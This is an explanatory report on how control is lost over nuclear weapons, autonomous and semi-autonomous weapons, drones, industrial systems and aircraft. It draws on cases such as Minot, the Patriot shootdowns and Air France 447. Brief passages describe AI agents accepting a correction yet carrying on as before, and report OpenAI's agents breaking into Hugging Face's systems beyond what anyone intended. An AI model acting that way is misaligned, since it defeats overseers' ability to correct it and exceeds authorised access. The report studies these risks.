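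| Arrangement | False orders passed | True orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three checks, all must approve | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 100 |
| Three checks, any one may approve | About 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three checks, two must approve | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error compared with a single check, so the "always" and "never" requirements conflict only in some designs. But it lets through about 300 times as many false orders as requiring all three, a serious drawback when one mistake could start a nuclear war.

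These results depend heavily on the checks failing independently. Suppose each check still passes 1 per cent of false orders, but one false order in 1,000 comes with something that gets past all three checks, such as stolen codes. The three checks together would then pass about one false order in 1,000 instead of one in a million. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly improve that figure, but it would block still more true orders.

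Real checks often share weaknesses and may rely on the same information. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, recounts how a wrongly installed training tape and a failed 46-cent computer chip each produced a warning of some 200 Soviet missiles. Anyone who decided from those displays would have made the same mistake. The American warning system therefore uses two physically different kinds of sensor. According to Harvey, satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars detect the missiles 10 to 20 minutes later. This protects against a faulty sensor, but not against a fault in equipment that handles the data from both.

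Parts can also interact in ways that nobody has foreseen. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a Navy pilot who was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software selected a better-placed missile, which was live. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed. Because no part failed, multiplying the failure rates of the separate parts would not have revealed the danger.

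### Goldsboro, 1961, and Minot, 2007

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that became public in 2013. He was a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the bombs' safety equipment. The break-up pulled out the same rods that a deliberate release would have pulled out. One bomb then went through much of its arming sequence and came down by parachute. Jones concluded that three of its four safety mechanisms had provided no protection. The fourth was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", which the crew had left on safe. Jones thought it credible that an electrical short during the break-up could have operated the switch.

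The other bomb fell without an open parachute and buried itself in a field. Investigators found its switch pointing to "armed". The impact had apparently turned the indicator, and had also damaged contacts that the bomb needed to explode.

It is fair to say that the last safeguard worked, but the accident had defeated several others together because it reproduced the physical signs of a deliberate release. Later designs try to prevent this. *Nuclear Surety* describes two electrical gates, called stronglinks, that separate the firing system from any source of power. One opens only for a complex pattern of pulses that a person must enter and that the weapon does not store. The other opens for a different pattern, which the weapon supplies after it senses the correct flight path. Lightning or a crushed cable is extremely unlikely to produce either pattern. The weapon also cannot explode without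 a weaklink, a part that fails in heat or shock before the stronglinks do. The department requires the probability of accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident.

These devices would not have prevented the mistake at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. On 29 August 2007, airmen there loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried inert payloads, but six had nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day. Nobody realized the warheads were missing for about 36 hours, until a ground crew at Barksdale noticed them hours after the aircraft landed.

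The crews who took the missiles out of storage, towed them and loaded them should each have discovered the error, as should the aircrew, whose navigator checked only the side with the inert missiles. If four teams each had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the error, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. A better explanation than four independent lapses is that each team assumed an earlier one had checked. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had been declining for more than a decade.

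At Minot, the custodians did not know what weapons they had. In control theory, this would be a failure of observation, since guards cannot regain control of a weapon without knowing it is missing. Neither positive nor negative control, in Feaver's sense, failed completely, because nobody ordered the use of the warheads or tried to use them.

### Do safety devices make accidents more likely?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan argued that safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to one at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

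Sagan also describes a safeguard against false warnings. SAC kept a B-52 with nuclear bombs circling near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether the base had come under attack. In January 1968 one of these aircraft crashed a few miles from the base. If its bombs had detonated and destroyed the radar, the evidence reaching American commanders would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack.

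Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Redundancy makes such a system more complex. Sagan later added that backups can make people careless, and that each extra guard is another person who could turn traitor.

Protective measures can also cause trouble outside the United States. In a 2013 commentary on nuclear security crises, Pauly and Sagan discuss the Soviet withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons from Azerbaijan during the unrest of 1990. Moving the weapons to safety exposed them to a crowd at an airfield. Pakistan faces an ongoing version of this problem, because dispersing its weapons makes them harder for an enemy to destroy but easier to steal than keeping them locked in a guarded store.

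High-reliability theorists disagree with Perrow's pessimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, constant training, backup for people and equipment, and a culture that lets junior staff halt an operation. On this view, redundancy works if the organisation maintains it well. La Porte and Rochlin objected to treating the two theories as rivals, because they had set out to explain how some organisations succeed and had not claimed that accidents could never happen.

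The best evidence for the optimists is that no accident has ever caused a nuclear weapon to produce a nuclear explosion. Leveson credits conservative engineering, especially simple mechanical devices and the avoidance of software. However, the record is too short to confirm the official safety targets. The Pentagon's published list has 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so the record falls far short of establishing odds of one in a million. Some of the bombs also had no nuclear core and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

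Case studies do not settle the dispute either. In the same volume as Pauly and Sagan, Feaver's *Nuclear Command and Control in Crisis* notes that optimists expect apparent near misses to look less alarming on closer inspection. Feaver found some support for optimism in the break-up of the Soviet Union, when the custodians' professionalism partly protected the arsenal from political chaos, but thought the Soviet case favoured the pessimists on balance. Minot fits both theories well, because it was an organisational failure of the kind good management should prevent, yet it happened in an organisation long thought to be well managed.

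### Human control of the decision to launch

Governments have long presented a human as the final safeguard. Hill and Gerras (2024) write that American leaders assured the public during the Cold War that a "human in the loop" would always control the use of nuclear weapons. The usual example of why this matters is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported an American attack in 1983. Kania (2018) explains in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Petrov judged the report a false alarm because a real attack would have involved far more than a few missiles.

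Petrov was a useful check because he relied on something other than the computer's report. An officer who trusted the display would have repeated its error. Kania warns that people tend to defer to automated advice, and cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its combat system misidentified the aircraft. In the three-check example, a person who always agreed with the machine would add no protection against false orders.

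Recent commitments to human control of nuclear weapons differ in how much of the decision process they cover. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was the first such statement between the two countries, but it did not mention the information leaders would use to decide. A president could keep full control of the decision while an AI system selected which warnings and options the president saw.

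In December 2024 Congress wrote a policy on AI into the annual defence act. Under the policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The policy sets no test of whether a particular system complies. "Positive" has yet another sense here, that of a person actively doing something. This requirement mainly serves negative control, since a launch cannot proceed if the person does nothing.

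A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 addressed the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. Some engineers would go further than these commitments. Leveson argues that nuclear command systems should exclude AI altogether, because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough.

Hayes reported in March 2026 that US Strategic Command's leaders want AI to support decisions and monitor networks, while insisting that "humans will always stay in control". The command's June 2020 testing instruction, which Hayes obtained, grades some radio links as satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 per cent. It has no comparable measure for an AI system's errors or for how people respond to the AI's advice, although the command may have revised the instruction since.

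## Command and control, and three ways to lose it

Nuclear launch authority is a special case of command and control, which the US military's dictionary of terms defines as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission. NATO's glossary defines the two words separately. Command is an individual's authority to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is a commander's narrower authority over part of what another organisation does, together with responsibility for seeing that orders are carried out. A commander can therefore control a unit's movements for a week without commanding it.

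These definitions concern obedience and communication more than physical stability. If a bomber flies straight and level past the point where it should have turned back, it is stable in the engineers' sense, but its commander has lost control of it. A lorry that skids off an icy road while its crew follow headquarters' orders is physically unstable but still under command.

Commanders cannot decide everything themselves. Under US doctrine, they may delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible for the result. They also state their intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and intended outcome, so that subordinates can act sensibly if the plan breaks down and no new orders arrive. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge, and the commander's intent is to keep the enemy from crossing the river. If the enemy starts building another crossing two miles upstream, a captain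 who stays at the bridge follows the order but defeats its purpose, while one who moves upstream without asking is still under control in the sense that matters to the commander. Acknowledging an order proves little by itself about whether a subordinate is under control. AI agents, for example, can accept a correction and carry on as before.

People also need to know who holds control at a given moment. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's steering system was in a backup mode that let crew in different parts of the ship take control, and the crew did not know which station controlled which propeller.

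Commanders can lose control because their orders do not get through, because a subordinate or machine does something they did not intend, or because somebody else starts giving the orders. The remedies differ, and a remedy for one kind of loss can make another more likely.

### When the link fails

A drone pilot depends on a radio link, and hills, interference, a fault or enemy jamming can break it. Operators therefore load a lost-link procedure, which the autopilot follows when commands stop arriving. Typically the aircraft continues for a short time in case the link returns, then flies a preset route to a place where it can circle safely while the pilot tries to reconnect. If the link stays down, the aircraft returns to base, lands at another chosen site or ends the flight where it can do little harm. In the United States, a special transponder code, 7400, alerts air traffic controllers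 that a drone has lost its link.

During this time the pilot cannot send orders but knows what the aircraft should do next. The pilot has, in effect, given the orders in advance, much as the Strategic Air Command did when it told bomber crews to turn back if they heard nothing. But nobody can revise those orders if the situation changes.

American civil aviation law also provides for such failures. Under 14 CFR 107.19, the remote pilot of a small drone is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The pilot must ensure that the drone will pose "no undue hazard" to people, other aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it "for any reason". Pilots can meet this requirement without a perfect link, but they have to consider before take-off where the drone will be if control fails, since it would do much less harm falling into an empty field than into a crowd.

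A lost-link procedure can itself fail. On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, a little over an hour into a test flight. A software fault prevented the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city, before operators restored the link and brought it back. Nobody was hurt, and the Navy grounded its other Fire Scouts while it investigated. The helicopter apparently flew steadily throughout, so an engineer checking only its speed and attitude would have seen nothing wrong.

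An armed drone's lost-link procedure must also settle whether the aircraft may attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, addressed this for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon aboard an unmanned platform was not to select and attack new targets on its own. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the directive, omits that rule. It relies instead on a senior review, and exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if none of its modes is intended to work autonomously.

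Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to want weapons that need no communications link. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that such weapons could defend themselves or attack newly found targets where communications are impossible, though no person would be controlling them at the time.

### When a subordinate or machine acts beyond intent

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first, a British Tornado, was shot down on 23 March according to Ding and 24 March according to Scharre, and both men aboard died. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft should have revealed the mistake, but it worked badly, as it had in many training exercises. The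 battery could not fire without human approval. Its crew had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry that Ding cites, and they accepted the computer's classification.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

The other fatal incident came on 2 April, when the Army was keeping its Patriots on standby to prevent a repeat of the first. A battery detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so switching it to "ready" caused it to fire. For reasons investigators could not establish, the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its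 pilot.

A system can be very unlikely to make a mistake on any one occasion and still make several in a short war. Scharre counts two shootdowns in 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, while Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25 per cent. Both rates look high, but with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of occasions when a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft.

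Nobody disobeyed an order in either shootdown. An authorised person approved the attack on the Tornado, and the machine carried it out. The crew lacked a reason to doubt the screen and the time to find one. Scharre quotes Army researchers who described a general pattern among Patriot operators in which "control responsibility is ceded to the machine". In the F/A-18C shootdown, the operator understood the command as preparation, but the software treated it as an order to launch.

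Scharre sees the shootdowns as normal accidents, the kind that Perrow considered inevitable. Ding thinks this makes them sound too unpredictable. Operators and pilots knew about the identification problem, and some pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. Tests had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training.

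Ding traces such failures to the way the Pentagon buys software. In "waterfall" development, contractors complete the requirements, design, construction and testing in sequence. The soldiers who will use the system try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Researchers on an Army project began by examining the vigilance of Patriot operators. They ended by warning against blaming the operators too much, and they pointed to early design decisions.

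The Tornado case supports Ding's explanation well, because the main faults were known. The F/A-18C case fits the normal-accident theory better, as Ding partly concedes, since the false tracks would have been hard to discover during development. The evidence for the broader theory is more limited, consisting of three American accidents and one success, a flight-planning tool that programmers improved with constant user feedback during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Four cases cannot show how often waterfall development produces safe systems.

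People can also misread accurate information from a machine. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, according to the official investigation that Ding describes, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display had no indicator for the rate of climb or descent, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

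### How much damage a weapon can do before people intervene

In 2016 Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, set out to compare the risk of autonomous weapons with that of weapons that need human approval. He defines a loss of effective control as a situation in which a system no longer behaves as its operator intends. To keep control, an operator must be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it does something else.

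Systems become harder to predict as they grow more complex. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the crossing would affect the software. People's ability to correct a system depends on how they supervise it. A semi-autonomous system stops for approval before each action. A supervised system continues unless a person intervenes, and people cannot intervene in time with a fully autonomous one.

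Scharre's argument centers on what he calls damage potential, the harm that a failed system could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how powerful the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. He compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, the American HARM missile and the Harpy, which circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, and so make the same mistakes.

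| Weapon | Human decision | Time in the air | Likely limit on the damage if it misidentifies targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator launches it at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
| Harpy | Operator launches it into an area that may contain radars | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Operator approves each target | Long enough to search a wide area | One stray missile before the operator can halt further attacks |
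| Fully autonomous drone | Operator sends it to an area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

A rough formula makes the comparison clearer. If n weapons share a fault, each carries m missiles and attacks r wrong targets a minute, and people need t minutes to stop them, then the number of wrong attacks is

n × (the smaller of m and r × t)

Suppose a hypothetical drone carries six missiles and attacks a wrong target every two minutes. If people stop it after four minutes, it has made two wrong attacks. After 12 minutes it has made six and has no missiles left, so further delay adds no damage. If 40 such drones share the fault and nobody stops them, they make 240 wrong attacks, which is why the size of the fleet matters so much. Limited ammunition caps the damage each drone can do, a safeguard that the unstable systems of control theory lack.

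Scharre considers the fleet the gravest danger because identical copies of a program may all make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of human soldiers are very unlikely to do. However, his own evidence on the Patriot weakens this contrast. The Army's investigation criticised a whole community of operators for "trusting the system without question". People with the same training and screens can share a weakness, as the independent nuclear checks did when they relied on the same information.

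The argument also concerns the consequences of failure more than its probability. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, so its total risk could be lower in some uses. He also accepts that a person with a stop button may not always be able to use it. At motorway speed in dense traffic, a steering wheel gives the passenger of a self-driving car only "the illusion of control". Directive 3000.09 accounts for this by defining a supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By that standard, a stop button is not enough unless the operator has time to notice the failure and press it.

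A weapon could fail even if it identified its target correctly. A fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis might recognize an enemy radar and destroy it, starting a war its commander was trying to avoid. The radar would have been a proper target a day later. A weapon could also do harm without attacking anyone. John Borrie, a researcher whom Scharre credits, pointed out that an armed machine that no longer responded to commands would obstruct military operations like a mad guard dog, because nobody could safely go near it.

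### Meaningful human control

Scharre asked what makes human control effective, but not what makes it meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 proposed requiring it for every individual attack. The phrase concerns responsibility as well as safety, since supporters want people to direct the use of force closely enough that someone can properly be held accountable for it.

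The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a fuller account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

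A person's approval of each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for either condition. In the attack on the Tornado, everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to shoot down an ally, but the Patriot's classification did not respond to that reason, so tracking failed. Tracing was also doubtful, because the operator made the final decision without understanding how unreliable the classification was, and people who knew about the fault had no part in that decision.

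Tracking resembles obedience to a commander's intent, since both depend on whether an action serves the purpose behind an order. It is also close to the concern about misalignment, but not identical to it. A weapon that reliably carried out a commander's wish to massacre civilians would be aligned with its user, but would still fail to respond to moral reasons that its designers may have had.

Critics object that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. The two conditions do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, whose reasons prevail when a designer and a commander disagree, or how much an operator must understand. As they stand, a test engineer could not use them to pass or fail a weapon. But the vagueness has helped the phrase in diplomacy, because governments can endorse it while disagreeing about which weapons it would forbid.

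The US government prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is hardly more precise. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping this wording and failing to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version. According to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, American delegations have repeatedly objected in multilateral meetings to the word "control".

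The directive's other requirements are easier to test. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, a weapon must finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further instructions. Supporters of meaningful human control could similarly make their standard more usable by specifying limits on targets, duration and area. These limits would address the damage a weapon can do but would not settle who is responsible for it.

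### When somebody else takes control

The original 2012 text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 used "loss of control" mainly to mean losing control of a weapon to an enemy or a hacker, rather than a machine disobeying its operators. The directive required weapons to be robust enough to limit two dangers, unintended engagements and "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target.

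Other passages in the 2012 directive use the shorter phrase "loss of control of the system". This is probably an abbreviation, because one of those passages refers back to the paragraph that mentions unauthorised parties, though the short phrase could also cover a weapon that nobody controls. The directive already had a different term for a weapon attacking the wrong people because of its own software.

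The version amended in 2017 still contained the phrase "loss of control". The Department of Defense's 2023 revision replaced it with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic called the deletion problematic. However, the new wording describes the threat of hacking more clearly, since it names both the culprits and what they do. It is also broader in one respect, because an enemy can interfere with a weapon without taking it over.

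The revision kept the concern about machines that misbehave by themselves. It incorporated a principle the department had adopted in 2020 that people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. It also requires technologies that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Scharre (2023) connects this addition with the rise of deep learning, whose workings are often hard to interpret. The policy may change again, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

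Information security uses "loss of control" in a similar sense. The White House budget office's memorandum M-17-12, which took effect in January 2017, sets out how federal agencies should prepare for breaches of personal information. Its definition of a breach begins with "loss of control, compromise, unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized acquisition" and covers cases in which an unauthorised person obtains, or might obtain, the information. A laptop left on a train can qualify even if nobody opens it. The definition also covers authorised users who look at information for an unauthorised purpose, which is closer to the idea of treating AI as an insider threat. In both cases, the agency has lost control of the data, though the computer may be working perfectly.

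Industrial security specialists use the phrase "loss of control" for machinery. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a catalogue of the methods and effects of attacks on industrial control systems. The catalogue's "Loss of Control" entry describes attackers who seek a "sustained loss of control or a runaway condition", in which operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has stopped. A separate entry, "Denial of Control", covers temporary interruptions.

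One of MITRE's examples is an attack on a German steel mill, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported in 2014. The attackers used deceptive emails to enter the company's office network and moved from there to the production network. Control components failed, and operators could not shut down a blast furnace normally, which caused massive damage to the plant. The case combines two older meanings of lost control, since intruders gained unauthorized access and operators could no longer correct a physical process. But MITRE's entry appears in a catalogue of what attackers do, so readers will expect every loss of control to have a human adversary behind it.

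A security official who has worked with these documents may therefore hear "we could lose control of an advanced AI system" as a warning that somebody will steal or hijack it. The official would naturally ask "to whom?" and recommend stronger passwords, encryption, background checks and protection against tampering. Those are sensible measures for an AI developer, since a thief could misuse a stolen model and a hacker could redirect a working one. But even with all of them in place, a misaligned system could pursue the wrong aim while running on secure computers, under the accounts its owner had given it, with no intruder involved. The documents do not record how any official interpreted a warning about AI, so they show only that the misunderstanding is easy to make.

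A single event can also fit both interpretations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face had to deal with unauthorised access from outside, which breach procedures are meant to handle. OpenAI's own agents had gone beyond what anyone there intended, and keeping intruders out of OpenAI would not have prevented that.

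## Loss of control in flight as an accident category, 1990s to 2026

In aviation, loss of control usually means that an aircraft stalls, rolls over or dives while its pilots are trying to fly it safely, with no intruder or disobedient subordinate involved. Loss of control accounted for 3 per cent of all accidents in 2015 but 33 per cent of fatal ones, according to figures from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cited by the Flight Safety Foundation.

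### A common definition

In 2000, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a US partnership of government and industry formed in the late 1990s, published a study of loss-of-control accidents. CAST and ICAO also set up a joint team to give accident investigators a common vocabulary, so that countries could combine their accident counts and see which kinds of accident killed the most people. Since 2001, a group of specialists has met every year to sort the previous year's accidents into the shared categories.

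CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines loss of control in flight, or LOC-I, as "loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight". According to its notes, loss of control is an extreme form of deviation from the intended path. The category includes every stall, even one a crew causes deliberately for practice, and the swings that pilots cause by overcorrecting. These events count whether or not the crew recovers.

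Two exclusions greatly affect the loss-of-control statistics. If a crew flies a responsive aircraft into a mountain they have not seen, the accident counts as controlled flight into terrain, a separate category. If a broken component directly causes the loss of control, investigators record only a component failure.

### Wilborn and Foster's five envelopes

The official definition leaves investigators to judge when a deviation has become extreme. In 2004 James Wilborn of Boeing and John Foster of NASA proposed a way to measure it. They drew five flight envelopes, each a graph of two quantities with the limits of normal flight marked. Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield describe the five envelopes in *Loss of Control in Flight*:

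| Envelope | What the graph plots | What lies outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) against sideslip | An aircraft that is close to a stall or flying partly sideways |
| Unusual attitude | Pitch against bank | A nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees |
| Structural integrity | Load on the airframe against airspeed | An aircraft that is flying too fast or bearing too much load |
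| Dynamic pitch control | Expected pitch one second ahead against the pilot's pitch command | A nose that moves against the pilot's command, or too far with it |
| Dynamic roll control | Expected bank one second ahead against the pilot's roll command | A roll that goes against the pilot's command, or too far with it |

The last two envelopes add one second of movement to the aircraft's present angle, so an aircraft banked at 30 degrees and rolling at 15 degrees a second counts as banked at 45. Unlike the other three, these envelopes also show whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot asks.

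Wilborn and Foster then counted how many envelopes an aircraft had exceeded. Normal manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, rarely exceed more than one. Exceeding two is a borderline case, and exceeding three or more is loss of control. For example, an airliner that banks to 50 degrees has exceeded one envelope. If it then dives beyond its maximum speed and keeps rolling while the pilot holds the control hard the other way, it has exceeded three.

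Wilborn and Foster chose the threshold of three because it suited their records, 24 sets of flight data that CAST had compiled. They had no theoretical basis for it and called it only "a good working definition". Eleven of the 24 events began with a stall and six with a roll caused by sideslip.

The method also made it possible to time how quickly crews lost control. APS, a company that trains pilots to recover from such events, reports that Wilborn and Foster examined six airline accidents. In five of them, less than ten seconds passed between the first upset and the loss of control, and in that time the crew had to notice the problem, understand it and respond correctly. The sample is small, however, and all six accidents date from the early to mid-1990s, according to APS's *The Time Critical Nature of Airplane Upset Recovery*.

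Macedo and colleagues tested whether the envelopes match pilots' sense of control. Six experienced test pilots flew a simulated Boeing 777 with various faults, such as a failed engine, a weakened elevator or ice on the wings. After each task, they rated the aircraft's handling on a standard ten-point scale, on which ten means that the pilot lost control. The ratings rose with the number of envelopes breached, but the link was weak to moderate, and the two methods seldom identified the same events as control problems. Part of the reason is that the scale also measures effort. A pilot working very hard to hold a damaged aircraft steady may rate its handling very poor even if the aircraft stays inside every envelope.

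### The safe set

In *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, a 2009 NASA-funded analysis, the control engineers Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues objected that loss of control was "not well-defined in terms suitable for rigorous control systems analysis". Pilots tend to report it when an aircraft does not respond as they expect, so a novice and a veteran might describe the same flight differently. The five envelopes are more consistent, and Kwatny and colleagues thought them important for classifying accidents. But designers cannot use them to predict how ice or a jammed rudder would make it easier to lose control of an aircraft.

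Their alternative accounts for the limits on an aircraft's thrust and control surfaces. The safe set consists of the states inside the flight envelope from which some use of the controls would keep the aircraft inside it. This set closely resembles the recoverable region in control theory, except that the aim is to stay within limits rather than to return to a target.

The safe set is usually smaller than the envelope, so an aircraft can be within all its permitted limits and already certain to break one, "no matter how clever the pilot or the control system". Kwatny and colleagues propose a strict definition under which an aircraft is out of control once it leaves the safe set, which may be some time before it leaves the envelope.

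One worked example used NASA's computer model of an airliner scaled down to 5.5 per cent of full size. The envelope allowed speeds from 90 to 240 feet per second and a flight path up to 22 degrees above or below the horizontal. Nearly all of this envelope was safe, except the corner where the aircraft was slow and already descending steeply. There, its wings could not produce enough lift to level out in time, and the descent steepened past 22 degrees even with full thrust and full elevator.

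An aircraft that leaves the safe set can be "out of control and yet recoverable", because the pilot may be able to bring it back. In one simulation, the model airliner stalled in a turn and went into a spinning dive. After ten seconds, the researchers reset the controls to the positions for steady flight, and the aircraft recovered by itself after falling about 1,400 feet. Distances grow in proportion to size in models of this kind, so a full-size airliner would need roughly 25,000 feet for the same recovery, which is possible from cruising height but not soon after take-off.

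Kwatny and colleagues also explained why so many accidents begin with a stall. As an aircraft nears its stalling speed, its controls gradually lose the power to correct its motion, and a tiny change in speed can alter how it responds. With the controls fixed, the model held a steady turn at 90 feet per second. At 87 it rolled violently from side to side, and at 85, about its stalling speed, it fell steeply and erratically. A pilot used to flying the aircraft at normal speeds may find that the same control movements no longer work.

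### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the aircraft's pitot tubes, the forward-facing pipes used to measure airspeed. In *Aircraft Loss of Control*, Belcastro, Newman and colleagues list the flight among eight accidents and incidents involving blocked air-pressure sensors. They attribute one of the eight, evidently this flight, to conditions worse than the tubes were designed for.

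Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off, and the flight computers changed to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. Nothing was wrong with the wings, engines or controls. The crew needed only to hold a known pitch and power setting until the speed readings returned, which took less than a minute.

Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed, and the stall warning sounded. Lowering the nose would have restored the airflow over the wings, but the pilot mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft stalled and fell at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised.

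The stall warning then made the situation more confusing. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when holding the nose up had reduced the measured speed so much that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed became valid again and the warning returned. The captain came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency, but nobody there identified the stall in time. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off, and all 228 people aboard died.

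In this accident, the crew had time, height and working controls, and the aircraft was probably recoverable for much of the fall, but they did not understand what it was doing.

Other crews have made the same mistake. *Airplane State Awareness* (Rosenkrans, 2015) includes a case described by Michael Snow, a Boeing specialist in human performance. In 2005 a West Caribbean Airways jet over Venezuela slowed gradually for ten minutes on autopilot until it stalled. The captain thought the engines were failing and pulled back on the controls, although the first officer said, "It's a stall, captain." The aircraft took more than three minutes to fall. Snow helped lead a CAST team that studied 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's attitude or energy. The team found ineffective alerts and a badly handled distraction in all 18, and in two-thirds of them the crew's actions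 made matters worse.

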